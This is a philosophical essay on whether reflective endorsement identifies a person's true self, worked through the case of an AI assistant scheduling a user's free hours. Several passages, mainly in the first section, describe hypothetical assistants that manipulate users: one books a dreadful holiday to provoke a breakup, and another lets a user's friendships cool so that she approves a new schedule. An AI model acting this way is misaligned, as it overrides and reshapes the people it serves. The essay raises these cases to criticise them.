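# Reflective endorsement as the test of a person's true self

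## A person with conflicting parts, and the question of which one to serve

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of one of her own desires after thinking it over, or the approval she would give if she thought it over under stated conditions. It matters to anyone who acts on someone else's behalf, because people often have conflicting desires. Suppose a man wants to stop drinking and also wants a drink. A helper, such as a therapist, a friend or an AI system, cannot satisfy both desires. One proposal is that the helper should serve the desire that the person endorses on reflection. On this view, reflection identifies the person's true self, the part or standpoint whose wishes count as the person's own and have authority over the rest.

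The proposal depends on a distinction between two levels of desire. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004), a journal article on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the standard schema. A first-order desire has the form "A wants to X", where X is an action, such as seeing friends. A second-order desire has the form "A wants to want to X", where the object is another desire. In his lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), Frankfurt traces the second level to a human ability to step back and watch what is going on in one's own mind. People who do this can approve or disapprove of what they find, and can want to be different.

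Reflective endorsement requires more than a second-order desire. Someone may spend an hour wishing she did not care about her job, then drop the wish after lunch. To count as endorsement, approval must survive some thought, and a full account has to specify how much thought, with what information and in what state of mind. It also has to specify which attitude counts as approval, and theories of identification (of what makes a desire one's own) disagree about that.

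### Describing a person as parts

A part, or subagent, is a set of motives within a person that someone describes as having its own aims. A decomposition is one way of dividing a person's behaviour and motives into parts. Saying that a part "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its motives push in one direction, and need not imply that there are small people inside the head.

Parts therapy describes a person as having conflicting parts. Some economists do too, because many patterns of choice do not fit any single consistent ranking of the options. In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman (2007) explain such choices as a compromise among conflicting preferences that the person holds at once, and then use those preferences to judge whether a change makes the person better or worse off. In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2012)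 study a class of models from economics, psychology and marketing in which a choice comes from combining several utility functions, each a numerical scoring of the options.

Suppose Mara gives an AI assistant control of her 15 free hours a week. She now spends 10 of them with friends and 5 on a book she is writing. One part of her wants the book and another wants the friends. A third part watches the other two and condemns the wish for company. Mara expresses this third part when she says, as she often does, "I want to be someone who works." If the assistant follows her behaviour, it will schedule 10 hours for friends and 5 for the book, but if it follows the third part, it will schedule all 15 for the book.

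### Three readings of "what the person wants"

The difficulty is familiar in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, object that the usual picture of an AI system aligned with a human treats the human as having no internal parts. They ask whether the human would count as aligned with herself under the same definition, and they think that for most definitions the answer is unclear or no.

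Their toy model of the human has parts with different goals, a world model that all the parts share, and a rule that uses the world model to turn those goals into action. Mara's parts agree that an evening with friends is an evening without writing, but they disagree about how to spend the evening. The rule, whatever it is, currently yields 10 and 5.

In such a model, "what Mara wants" has at least three plausible readings. It may mean the output of the rule, in which case she wants 10 and 5 and the assistant should leave her calendar alone. It may mean what each part wants, in which case the assistant has incompatible requests and no instruction to follow. Or it may mean the output of a Pareto-optimal rule, under which no part could get more of what it wants without another part getting less.

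The Pareto reading excludes very little in Mara's case, even though it sounds like the fair one. Suppose one part always prefers an extra hour with friends and the other two always prefer an extra hour on the book. Then every full division of the 15 hours is Pareto-optimal, whether it is 10 and 5 or 0 and 15, because moving any hour leaves some part worse off. The standard does rule out spending an hour on neither friends nor the book. It also favours gains that leave no part worse off, such as writing on mornings when no friend is free. To choose between the divisions, the assistant still has to decide how much each part should count, which was the original question.

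Kulveit and Hadshar illustrate how this can go wrong with two cases. In one, a user asks an assistant to make her more productive at work, and the assistant reasons that she would give work more attention if she stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art. It understands that she does not "really want" this, but obeys anyway. In the other, a user asks for a holiday destination for herself and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner dialogue, concludes that she would decide on reflection to leave him, and books somewhere dreadful to provoke a quarrel. Both cases are caricatures, but the second should worry anyone drawn to reflective endorsement, because the assistant does consult what the user would think on reflection. It goes wrong in how it works out the answer and how freely it acts on it.

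### Why the same behaviour allows several decompositions

So far we have taken Mara's parts as given. A real helper has to infer them from the 10 hours, the 5, and the remark about work. Several results suggest that behaviour alone is not enough to identify them.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model an agent and each of its parts mathematically, as sets of probabilities over outcomes. To get the whole agent's probability for an outcome, they raise each part's probability for it to the power of that part's weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. They prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of parts, from two upwards, all different from one another and from the whole.

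The odds that Mara spends a randomly chosen free hour with friends are 2 to 1. When the parts have equal weight, the combined odds are the geometric mean of the parts' odds, so all of the following decompositions reproduce her behaviour exactly.

| Decomposition | Odds of friends to book, part by part | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two moderate parts | 8:1 and 1:2 | 2:1 |
| Two extreme parts | 400:1 and 1:100 | 2:1 |
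| Three parts | 16:1, 4:1 and 1:8 | 2:1 |

A helper who served only the book-leaning part would give the book 10 hours a week under the moderate decomposition but nearly all 15 under the extreme one. Being sure of one part in advance doesn't help, because a second theorem by Lee and colleagues shows that an observer can fix some of the parts beforehand and still complete the decomposition, provided that she adds at least two more. In the last row of the table, for example, the observer fixes a part that leans 8 to 1 towards the book, and two sociable parts restore the balance.

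These are proofs that decompositions exist within one model of agency. Lee and colleagues do not require the parts to be anything a human could recognise, and most of the possible splits would mean nothing to Mara. Testing each split against more of her choices may not rule out the meaningless ones. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, the journal version of their earlier working paper, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show that even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine typically gets no testable predictions unless she also limits the number of selves. The working paper shows that, under one further assumption, the model generally needs at most five "reasons", or selves, for every "mistake" in the person's choices. Fitting everything Mara does is therefore a very weak test of a decomposition.

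The trouble arises even when a person is treated as a single agent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe such an agent with a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how good each action is in each situation, and the planner, which contains all of the person's biases, turns those scores into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Mara's week would therefore look the same whether she wanted what she does and pursued it competently, wanted nothing and followed a fixed routine, or wanted the reverse of everything she does and planned as badly as possible.

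Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the account, and they argue that the absurd accounts are among the simplest and that any sensible account has a rival of about the same complexity with the opposite goals. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the person's goals or reasoning that no amount of watching can supply.

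Some descriptions of Mara are still better than others. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, and infer that people share many of the needed assumptions. A friend of Mara's would dismiss the account on which she secretly hates everything she does. But the results show that a helper must already make value judgements to identify her parts from the record, before deciding which one to serve.

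Her remark about work is a good example because it fits at least two sensible ways of dividing her into parts. In the one given above, a third part stands outside the conflict and judges it, which makes the remark look like an impartial judgment. In the other, there are only two parts, and her condemnation of company expresses the motives behind the book, so the remark looks like one side arguing for itself.

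Green and Hojman's method does not yield a unique set of preferences either, so they characterise every set that would explain the choices and compute bounds on how much better or worse off a change could leave the person. A cautious helper can borrow the idea and act freely wherever a change is an improvement under every sensible decomposition. Moving Mara's writing to a quieter room probably meets this test, but moving 10 hours from her friends to her book does not.

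### Three questions inside "true self"

People who ask what someone's true self is may be asking which motives explain what she does, which have authority over what she should do or what others should do for her, or which other people regard as the real her. These questions can have different answers.

Frankfurt distinguishes most sharply between what explains a person's action and what has authority over him. A person may reject a desire and still be moved by it. Even if he cannot resist it, it has only a tyrant's power over him and "no legitimate authority". Frankfurt's example is a father who suddenly notices an impulse to kill the son he loves. If the father acted on the impulse, it would explain the act, but Frankfurt denies that it gives him even a weak reason to kill his son. He acknowledges that other philosophers disagree and hold that any desire gives its owner some reason, however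 slight, to satisfy it.

If Frankfurt is right and Mara has really disowned her wish for company, an assistant acting for her may ignore that wish. If his opponents are right, the wish keeps some claim on her time whatever she thinks of it. It is easy to agree that the father's impulse counts for nothing, because it comes from nowhere, connects with nothing else he cares about, and would be monstrous to act on. None of this is true of Mara's wish to see her friends, so his example does not settle her case. It is much less obvious that her disapproval alone could remove that wish's claim.

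Which side of a person others see as real is a question for psychology. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman review research on how ordinary people use the idea, and distinguish the true self from the self as a whole. When an addict is torn between staying sober and using drugs, both desires are his, yet people tend to regard one as more authentic. Strohminger and colleagues treat this as a fact about the people making the judgement, and keep it separate from the question of whether true selves exist. A helper should do the same. Mara's editor may be sure that the real Mara is a writer, and her oldest friend may be equally sure that she is the person who stays until the end of the party. The assistant can learn from this how they see her, but not why she spends 10 hours with friends, and being sure doesn't give either of them authority over her calendar.

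Reflective endorsement is a test of which of a person's desires have authority. It would be a poor explanation of what people actually do, since they often act on desires they would not endorse.

### What a usable test has to do

A helper who wants to apply reflective endorsement needs it to pick out one part or standpoint, or at least to make clear when it has failed to. Asking Mara which of her desires she would prefer to win may not resolve the conflict, because it brings in another set of preferences, and Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that preferences and preferences about preferences can settle into many different stable combinations. If one evening of thought leads her to 0 and 15 and another leads her to 8 and 7, the assistant can't yet use the test to decide what to do.

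The test must also avoid assuming its own answer. The dispute is over whether Mara's reflecting part, the part that approves and disapproves, should decide. If the assistant asks that part whether to obey it, the answer is certain before anyone has reflected.

A helper has to be able to detect the result. In the doctoral dissertation *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, Wakeman identifies two obstacles to this. The first is that, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued, competing descriptions of a person's beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour, so it is hard to say what behaviour would be evidence of a second-order desire in particular. The second is that asking the person may not settle the matter, because psychological research suggests that people lack introspective access to their own mental processes. Mara's sentence about work may report a settled second-order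 desire, but the assistant would hear the same words if she had picked them up from a parent or said them mainly when she was tired.

Finally, the test has to resist tampering, above all by the helper. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that a capable AI system trained to satisfy a person's overall verdict may learn how the parts produce that verdict, and may then win more approval by changing the parts. Mara's assistant could do this through her calendar, which it already controls. It could decline invitations for three months, let the friendships cool, and then ask her whether she endorses 0 and 15, and she might well say yes sincerely.

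## First choice: which attitude counts as endorsement

Mara's assistant needs a definition of endorsement before it can check whether she endorses anything. "I want to be someone who works" could express a desire about her own desires, express a judgement that writing is the best use of her evenings, or describe a trait she has noticed in herself over the years. Philosophers have based accounts of endorsement, or of what makes a desire a person's own, on each of these, and the accounts sometimes imply different uses of the 15 hours.

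### Wanting a desire to be effective

The best-known account is Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, or would move her if she acted. "Wanting to want" something can then mean wanting only to have the desire, or also wanting that desire to be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates the first sense with a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what craving feels like. The physician wants to feel a real inclination to take the drug, but he does not want to take it, and he may arrange things so that he couldn't take it even if the craving came.

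A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. The physician has no such volition, and he can want to want the drug without having any desire for it. But someone who wants a desire to be her will must already have that desire. (Frankfurt allows for odd exceptions, such as a man who wants to share whatever desire moves someone he admires.) In Frankfurt's example, which resembles Mara's case, a man wants the desire to concentrate on his work to be what motivates him. He therefore already wants to concentrate on his work, but this desire may not be the one that moves him when he acts.

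A helper can easily confuse the two wishes. Suppose the main character of Mara's book is a hermit, and Mara says she would love to know what it is like to want no company. She is in the physician's position. If the assistant responded by clearing her evenings, it would be mistaking her curiosity about a desire for a wish to act on it.

Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions make someone a person. He calls a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but no second-order volitions, and so does not care which desire moves it. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults sometimes act wantonly. A wanton can still reason carefully about how to get what it wants.

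Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three addicts who have the same irresistible addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. By forming this volition, Frankfurt says, he identifies himself with the desire to refrain and makes it "more truly his own", while he withdraws from the craving. This is why he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will, although the craving is his too. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires but has no preference about which one moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

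A helper who applied this theory would side with the unwilling addict's desire to refrain and with the willing addict's desire for the drug. The theory doesn't tell the helper which of the wanton addict's desires to side with, because he endorses neither. Most people are like him about some things. Mara may care a great deal about which desire moves her on weekday evenings but never have cared whether she writes or sees friends on a Sunday. In that case she has endorsed neither desire for Sundays, and the assistant should not infer an endorsement from what she said about the rest of the week.

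If Mara's remark does express a second-order volition, Frankfurt's account identifies her with the wish to write, and the assistant should favour the book, though by how much is less clear. Mara may want the wish to write to prevail on three evenings and be happy for it to lose on the others. The remark alone does not justify moving from a split of 10 and 5 to one of 0 and 15.

Frankfurt also says, in a footnote, that a person may form a second-order volition capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and that he places no essential restriction on its basis. It does not require deliberation either, since some people are spontaneously moved by kindness when they want to be kind. So a second-order volition is not enough for reflective endorsement, which has to survive some thought. Thinking can even leave a person without a second-order volition. Frankfurt warns that someone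 whose second-order desires conflict may end up with no preference about which first-order desire should be her will.

Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, points out a further ambiguity in the term. Frankfurt counts a first-order desire as a volition only if it moves the person to act, yet he credits the unwilling addict with a second-order volition that fails. Stump reserves "second-order volition" for a second-order desire that succeeds in making the corresponding first-order desire the person's will. On this usage, Mara has no second-order volition on the evenings when she means to write but goes out instead. Those are the evenings when she might want help, so a helper needs Frankfurt's wider usage.

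Following Thomas Aquinas, Stump adds the condition that a person forms a second-order volition only if her intellect represents the will she wants to have as good under some description. This requires a judgement of value, but only a weak one, since the reasoning behind it may be hasty, invalid or unconscious.

### Judging what is worth doing

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) gives priority to judgements of value. He distinguishes two systems within a person. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what to do, all things considered. Her values are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". The two systems overlap, because valuing something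 involves wanting it to some degree, but a person can also want what she does not value.

Watson's examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The mother assigns no value at all to drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. These urges are momentary, like the impulse of Frankfurt's father, but Watson thinks a person can also see no value in acting on a lasting desire that is easy to explain. He imagines a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and compares him with a celibate who has decided that abstinence will give him the most fulfilling life. The first man sees no loss in giving up sex, whereas the celibate sees some value in sex and considers the loss worth bearing.

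Watson grants that such cases may be rare. Even the man who thinks his desires are evil might have to admit that acting on them would be pleasant. A frustrated desire also causes suffering, which gives the person a reason to deal with it, though tranquillisers or cold showers might work as well as satisfying it. More often, a person values what she desires, but the strength of her desire is out of proportion to how much she values it.

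Mara's assistant can use this comparison to ask her whether she would lose anything by missing her friends if she spent this evening writing. If she says yes, but the book is worth it, she is in the celibate's position. The assistant should then give the book more time and still look for chances to see friends that don't interfere with it. If she says no, her wish for company counts only as a source of discomfort, and anything that dulled her loneliness would do as well as a friend. It would be surprising if this were true of Mara, so the assistant should want more than one remark before acting on it.

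Watson's judgements are first-order because they concern actions. People often come to value an option they had not previously wanted. Suppose a library invites Mara to teach a writing class. She asks whether the class is worth an evening, not which of her desires she would like to be moved by. If she decides that it is, her reasons for teaching are also reasons to want to be moved by the desire to teach, so a second-order volition follows from her judgement. Watson concludes that the judgement comes first and explains whatever special status the volition has. He also objects that a second-order volition is only one more desire and needs something else to give it authority.

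We cannot tell whether a person values something just from the fact that she wants it. Watson notes that someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because eating is pleasant or because she wants to be well nourished. Mara may likewise want to write because she enjoys it, because she thinks the book is worth writing or because her parents taught her that idle evenings are shameful. Watson treats desires that come only from upbringing like appetites, since they can persist without any judgement in their favour. His example is someone who still shrinks from divorce although she sees no justification for staying married. Such attitudes are easy to mistake for values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they go against them. Mara's guilt after a party is therefore poor evidence that she values the book more than the party.

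Discounting her wish for company because it arises unprompted would also be a mistake. Watson points out that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them, and that they also value having the appetite. Most people would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules fed them and ended their hunger. If Mara values her friendships this way, the assistant would not help her by getting her to stop wanting company.

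On Watson's account, the assistant should help Mara divide her hours in the way she judges best, which may not be what either the sociable part or the book-loving part of her wants.

### Wanting to want, after imagining it fully

Someone who thinks of valuing as a judgement has to explain why valuing motivates people. Michael Smith sets out the problem at the start of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989). Judging an act right seems to be a belief, but it also seems necessarily connected with having some motive to act. Motives consist at least partly of desires, and it is hard to see how a belief could guarantee a desire. The connection is easier to explain if valuing is itself a kind of desire.

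David Lewis takes this second route. He defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For a helper, "we" can be just Mara. To value something, on Lewis's view, is to desire to desire it. If an addict desires his high but hates desiring it, and wishes he desired an ordinary sober day instead, he values the sober day. Conditions are ideal when the person has the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means imagining as vividly and thoroughly as possible what having it would be like.

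To apply this to Mara, the assistant would ask her to imagine a Thursday in the fourth month of 0 and 15, with the phone quiet and a chapter going badly, and then the finished book in her hands. She would also imagine the same period at 10 and 5, with the friends and the unfinished manuscript. If she still wanted to want the work, she would value it. Lewis asks more of her than Frankfurt does, because a passing remark would satisfy Frankfurt's definition if it expressed a real volition.

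In another respect, Lewis requires less. Wanting to desire something does not entail already desiring it, so Mara can value something that no part of her wants. She might wish she cared about her neighbours but find that she doesn't. A helper choosing among her existing parts would then find none that cares about them. Frankfurt's physician is also a problem for Lewis's formula, because he desires to desire the drug, yet it would be odd to say that he values it. A helper who uses the formula should add the requirement that the person want the desire for the sake of its object, and not to find out what having it is like.

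There is a good reason to stop at second-order desires, which is that people can want values they don't have. If valuing something means desiring to desire it, then a third-order desire is a desire to value something. Mara might value her book but wish, for her peace of mind, that she didn't. If the assistant went by her third-order desire, it would confuse what she values with what she would like to value.

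### What lasts

The accounts so far all treat the person's own approval as decisive. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, think that a desire can be a person's own without that approval. They distinguish a desire's strength from how stable that strength is under experience, new information and reflection. Someone may want to watch late-night films as much as she wants to play the guitar, although a little thought would weaken only her desire to watch films. They call a desire robust if its strength is stable in this way, and they count robust desires as the person's own. On their account, a person identifies with such a desire if she recognises that it is characteristic of her.

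The same holds for beliefs. Sayre-McCord and Smith imagine a mother who is equally confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the best team in Australian Rules football. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, but nothing would change her mind about her son, because she never based that belief on evidence. They count the belief about her son as her own, whether or not it is reasonable.

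They raise two objections to the higher-order account. First, it does not extend to beliefs, since wanting to have a belief and wanting it to guide one's actions looks more like wishful thinking than identification. Second, it blurs the difference between what is a person's own and what ought to be. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to be moved by her desire to drink, even though that desire remains a central part of who she is and she could not honestly disown it. They grant that the account may still describe which desires a person willingly owns.

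Suppose Mara's wish for company has lasted for twenty years, through two moves and a divorce, while her disapproval of it appears each January and fades by March. The wish is then hers, even when she disapproves of it, and the disapproval is not. If both have lasted, both are hers. The assistant cannot infer from this that either should determine what goes on her calendar, because Sayre-McCord and Smith say that robustness has no normative significance by itself. An addiction or a childhood trauma can make a desire as robust as careful thought can.

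In their view, a person values something when she desires it and also believes that it is good, so a higher-order desire is not enough. Suppose a woman has a desire and wants it to move her, but thinks that one or both of these desires would not survive if she used her reason properly. Given that doubt, they find it incredible that she values what she desires. The argument assumes, for the sake of the example, that believing something is good means believing that a desire for it would survive experience, information and reflection. A defender of second-order volitions could reply that the woman values the thing half-heartedly. Even so, a helper who knew of her doubts would be unwise to rely on her approval.

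### When Mara wants to want one thing and values another

Suppose the assistant learns more. Mara belongs to a writers' group that admires discipline, and at present she wants her wish to write to outweigh any competing invitation. After imagining both lives in detail, she still wishes she were someone who wanted to stay in. Yet when the assistant asks her on a calm afternoon how best to spend her 15 hours, she says that her friends matter more than the book and that about 9 hours should go to them and 6 to writing. She has loved company and been interested in the book for decades, but her wish to be motivated by the book comes and goes with the group's meetings.

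| Account | What the assistant looks for | Result for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | A desire that a certain desire move her | The book, when the two compete |
| Watson | A judgement about what to do, all things considered | 9 hours for friends, 6 for the book |
| Lewis | A desire to desire, after full imagining | The book, with no number of hours |
| Sayre-McCord and Smith, on what is one's own | Stability over time | Both first-order wishes, but not the wish to be moved by the book |
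| Sayre-McCord and Smith, on valuing | A desire plus the belief that its object is good | Both, with friends judged better |

Watson says that the reasons for an action are also reasons for wanting to be moved towards it. If so, Mara's volition should have followed her judgement. But a reason for wanting to have a desire need not be a reason for acting on it. Stump supposes that Verkhovensky, a character in Dostoyevsky's *The Possessed*, wants to desire gambling because it would make his friends like him, and also wants not to desire it because giving it up would win a lady's admiration. Neither reason concerns whether gambling is worth his time. Mara may likewise want to want the work because the group would respect her for it. The assistant could ask whether she would still want to be the kind of person who wants the work if nobody in the group found out.

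Mara may also say that friends matter more than work only because people are supposed to say so. In that case, her wish to want the book is the more honest of the two attitudes. Calling one attitude a value and the other a desire does not show which of them she picked up from other people.

### Choosing an account for this purpose

Frankfurt and Watson were trying to explain free action, and Frankfurt also wanted to explain when people are responsible for what they do. A helper has to decide what would serve someone who has yet to act. In Frankfurt's view, even if someone else had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both of them could be fully responsible when he took the drug. That may be right about blame, which concerns an act and the will behind it, but it gives the addict's friend no reason to fetch the drug.

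Second-order volitions appeal to a helper mainly because they identify which of a person's existing desires the person wants to act on. They also suit people who know which desires they want to be rid of but could not describe a good life. The unwilling addict deserves help refusing the drug even without a theory of the good. But a volition with no good basis counts as much as one with an excellent basis. Lewis's requirement of full imagining excludes slogans that lose their appeal when the person pictures the life they describe, but meeting it takes a good deal of work.

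A judgement about what to do answers the helper's own question. It comes in amounts, so it can support 9 and 6, and it can include what Mara would lose by giving up an evening. Watson admits that the articulate life plan is "something of a fiction" for most people, but Mara doesn't need a life plan to judge how to spend her week. A more serious problem is that judgements can be badly wrong. Sayre-McCord and Smith discuss Huckleberry Finn, who thinks of Jim as someone's property and so believes he is making things worse by helping him escape from slavery. They hold that Huck acts freely because he is responding to the evidence of his and Jim's common humanity. A friend who followed Huck's judgement would have helped him turn Jim in.

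Stability is the easiest of these to check without relying on what Mara says, because her messages and calendars go back years. The assistant can use it to predict which attitudes she will probably still have next month, but not to decide which of them should prevail.

Mara's assistant should therefore begin with her judgement about the hours and check that she gives much the same answer on different days. If she still wants to want the work more than that judgement supports, it should ask her why. If she says that the book matters more to her than she had admitted, her judgement has changed, so the hours should change too. If she talks only about the group, the assistant should leave her evenings with friends as they are.

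## Second choice: where the endorsing stops

Suppose Mara tells the assistant that on weekday evenings, she wants her wish to write to take priority over her other wishes. A friend could ask why this wish about her wishes should count for more than the wishes themselves. If she answers that she has thought about it and approves of it, the friend can ask the same question about her approval. This creates a regress in which each endorsement seems to need a further endorsement to give it authority.

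The assistant also faces a circle. To find out what Mara endorses, it has to know which of the processes in her mind is her reflection, but it was dividing her into parts partly to find that out. People easily confuse this circle with the regress, because both start from a doubt about whether an endorsement is really hers. A philosopher could end the regress by explaining what makes some endorsement final, but a helper would still have to recognise that endorsement in Mara without having already taken sides among her parts.

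### A higher desire is one more desire

Frankfurt calls a creature that does not care which of its desires moves it a wanton. Watson raises the regress by asking whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. Mara might want to be moved by the book and also want to be moved by affection, but not care which wish wins. Watson concludes that bringing second-order volitions into a conflict only serves to "increase the number of contenders". A third-order desire would not help, because she might be indifferent at that level too. Watson (1982), introducing a reprint of Frankfurt's essay in *Free Will*, adds that a higher-order desire has no special authority unless the person identifies with it in turn. If so, Frankfurt's explanation of identification presupposes identification.

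Amit (2018), in *Rational Desire and Organic Holism of Justification*, describes Charles, who loves spending his days in cafés talking about poetry and philosophy. He grew up among people who ridiculed such things and cared only about material security, and they left him with a desire to desire practical activities. Then his mother makes a fortune, which he will inherit. He no longer sees any reason to avoid the cafés, but the second-order desire persists. Amit thinks the love of contemplation is clearly more Charles's own.

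Frankfurt could point out that Charles's second-order desire is not a volition, since he wants only to have practical desires, not to be moved by them. But we can change the case so that Charles still feels a pull towards being moved by them, and the verdict seems just as plausible. Mara could be in the same position if she left her writers' group, stopped caring what its members thought, and found that her wish to be disciplined no longer served a purpose.

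The difficulty extends beyond Frankfurt's theory. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), a journal article defending theories like his, quotes the philosopher John Christman on the general problem. Christman argues that any account on which a person's will must accept the desires that move her invites a regress when we try to explain that acceptance.

### Committing and deciding

Frankfurt had anticipated the difficulty in 1971. He admits that nothing in principle limits how many orders of desire a person can form, and he thinks that someone who kept forming them would be on the way to destroying herself as a person. But he thinks she can stop without being arbitrary. When she identifies decisively with a first-order desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Suppose the man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has no reservations about it. If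 someone asks whether he wants to want that, he can properly insist that the question does not arise. Frankfurt thinks it matters little whether we say the commitment generates endless confirming desires or makes questions about them pointless.

Watson replies that if being decisive just means refusing to consider higher orders, the stopping point is still arbitrary. If it means something more, then the commitment, rather than the order of the desire, makes a desire the person's own. A commitment need not even concern desires, since people usually commit themselves to courses of action. The objection matters in practice to a helper because Mara may refuse to discuss her evenings any further whether she has no doubts left or is sick of the question.

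As Amit notes, Frankfurt later accepted that orders of desire alone could not explain identification. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) he turned to decisions. In his comparison, described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone adds up a column of figures and checks the answer. She could keep checking for ever, but at some point she decides that no further checking is warranted. She can decide this without having ruled out that a conflict would ever turn up. A person can likewise decide which of her desires she stands behind. She is wholehearted when she is not divided about this, even if a desire she has rejected still troubles her.

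The comparison shows how stopping can be reasonable, but the two cases differ in an important way. The column has a correct total whether or not anyone stops, and checking is worthwhile because it tends to find that total. If the wish to write became Mara's own because she decided it was, there was no correct answer for her to find beforehand. If there was a correct answer, she only recognised it when she decided, and something else made the wish hers.

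Amit raises a related dilemma. If the decision rests on principles that already belong to the person, the regress returns, because on Frankfurt's account they can belong to her only through earlier decisions. If it rests on no principles of hers, it is hard to see why it counts as her own act. Amit imagines Charles becoming a writer and explaining that he decided to, for no reason and from no desire, as if dice had settled it. Frankfurt says that decisions aim to resolve conflict within the person, but Amit objects that he never explains why this aim should be the person's own.

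Amit also points out that a past decision is only a fact about the past unless the person still stands by it. So the assistant cannot hold Mara in June to what she resolved in January.

Some critics accept that a decision ends the regress. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* reports their complaint that this does not settle where the decision gets its authority, or what to say if someone else implanted the desires behind it. The complaint seems fair, since a committee's vote to end a debate does not make the last speaker right.

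### Having no wish to change

By the time of *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt was wary of giving decisions so much power. He says, in a line Amit quotes, that a person's will is real only if its character is "not absolutely up to him". He now explained identification through satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no inclination to change how things stand with her. Satisfaction in this sense is not a feeling of contentment or any further attitude. Mara would be satisfied with wanting the book to win if she understood that she wanted this and felt no pull to change.

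This ends the series, because the absence of a wish to change does not need anyone to endorse it. But a person may lack that wish for bad reasons, such as depression, exhaustion or resignation. Frankfurt tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the absence result from the person's understanding and evaluation of her own condition. The requirement is sensible, but it brings back an evaluation, and we can ask what gives that evaluation its standing. Taylor goes further in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, arguing that the account fails because it rests on the attitudes a person adopts towards her own desires.

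*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a more sympathetic reappraisal of the account, argues that critics who say it lacks normative foundations often overlook Frankfurt's aim of explaining how people avoid being passive in what they care about. That may defend Frankfurt, but a helper still needs a reason to act on what someone is satisfied with.

By this stage, Frankfurt's idea of identification had also moved some way from endorsement. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, he allows that one can identify with a desire without approving of it, or while thinking it trivial. The dissertation *Identification and Autonomy* argues that his notion became too broad to separate the desires that are a person's own from the rest. Suppose Mara has stopped minding that she goes out four nights a week, but still thinks two would be better. She may well be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, but the assistant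 would be wrong to report that she endorses the four nights.

### Stopping at values

Watson starts from judgements about what to do, so he doesn't need higher-order desires. On his view, a person's values make up her standpoint, the point of view from which she judges the world. She can reject some of them, but only from the standpoint of others she keeps. If she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint left and would lose her identity as an agent. So Mara's questioning has to leave some of her values in place, though Watson does not claim that any particular value is beyond question.

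The philosopher Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that unless Watson can give reasons for holding the values he calls rational, he has only shifted the regress from desires to values. In the chapter *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* she takes up the word "defensible" in his definition of values. If a person's ends really are defensible, nobody needs to question them further, but calling them defensible does not make them so. Piper imagines that her most urgent desire is to spend her evenings howling at the moon. She could sincerely make this the centre of her idea of a good life, and others could still ask why anyone should rank it above other desires.

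How serious this is depends on what the authority is for. Piper wants criteria that would show which desires a person should have, and Watson offers none. An assistant can help without such criteria. If it waited for proof that novels are worth writing, it could never help a novelist. It mainly needs to know which values Mara would stand by after questioning them, and Watson gives a good reason to think she would stand by some of them.

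Piper's second objection is harder for the assistant to set aside. Watson gives the self two independent sources of motivation, reason and appetite. Piper replies that this leaves open which one a person identifies with, and that Watson simply assumes it should be reason. Mara might regard her 9 and 6 as what she really thinks on one evening, and as something she says to sound balanced on another. Watson grants that a person may have more than one standpoint, and he is inclined to think that when the split is severe enough, this amounts to having none. If Mara were split that badly, the assistant would have to conclude that the test gives no result for her.

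### A motive that no one can stand back from

The standard explanation of an action cites a desire, a belief and the behaviour they cause, but it seems to leave out the person who acts. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), the philosopher David Velleman looks for a mental state that plays that person's role. It cannot be a motive that she could review, because she would be the one reviewing it and might reject it. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When Mara weighs an invitation against a chapter, this desire adds its force to whichever motive she has the better reasons to follow. That is why we can say that she decided, and not merely that she acted on her strongest urge.

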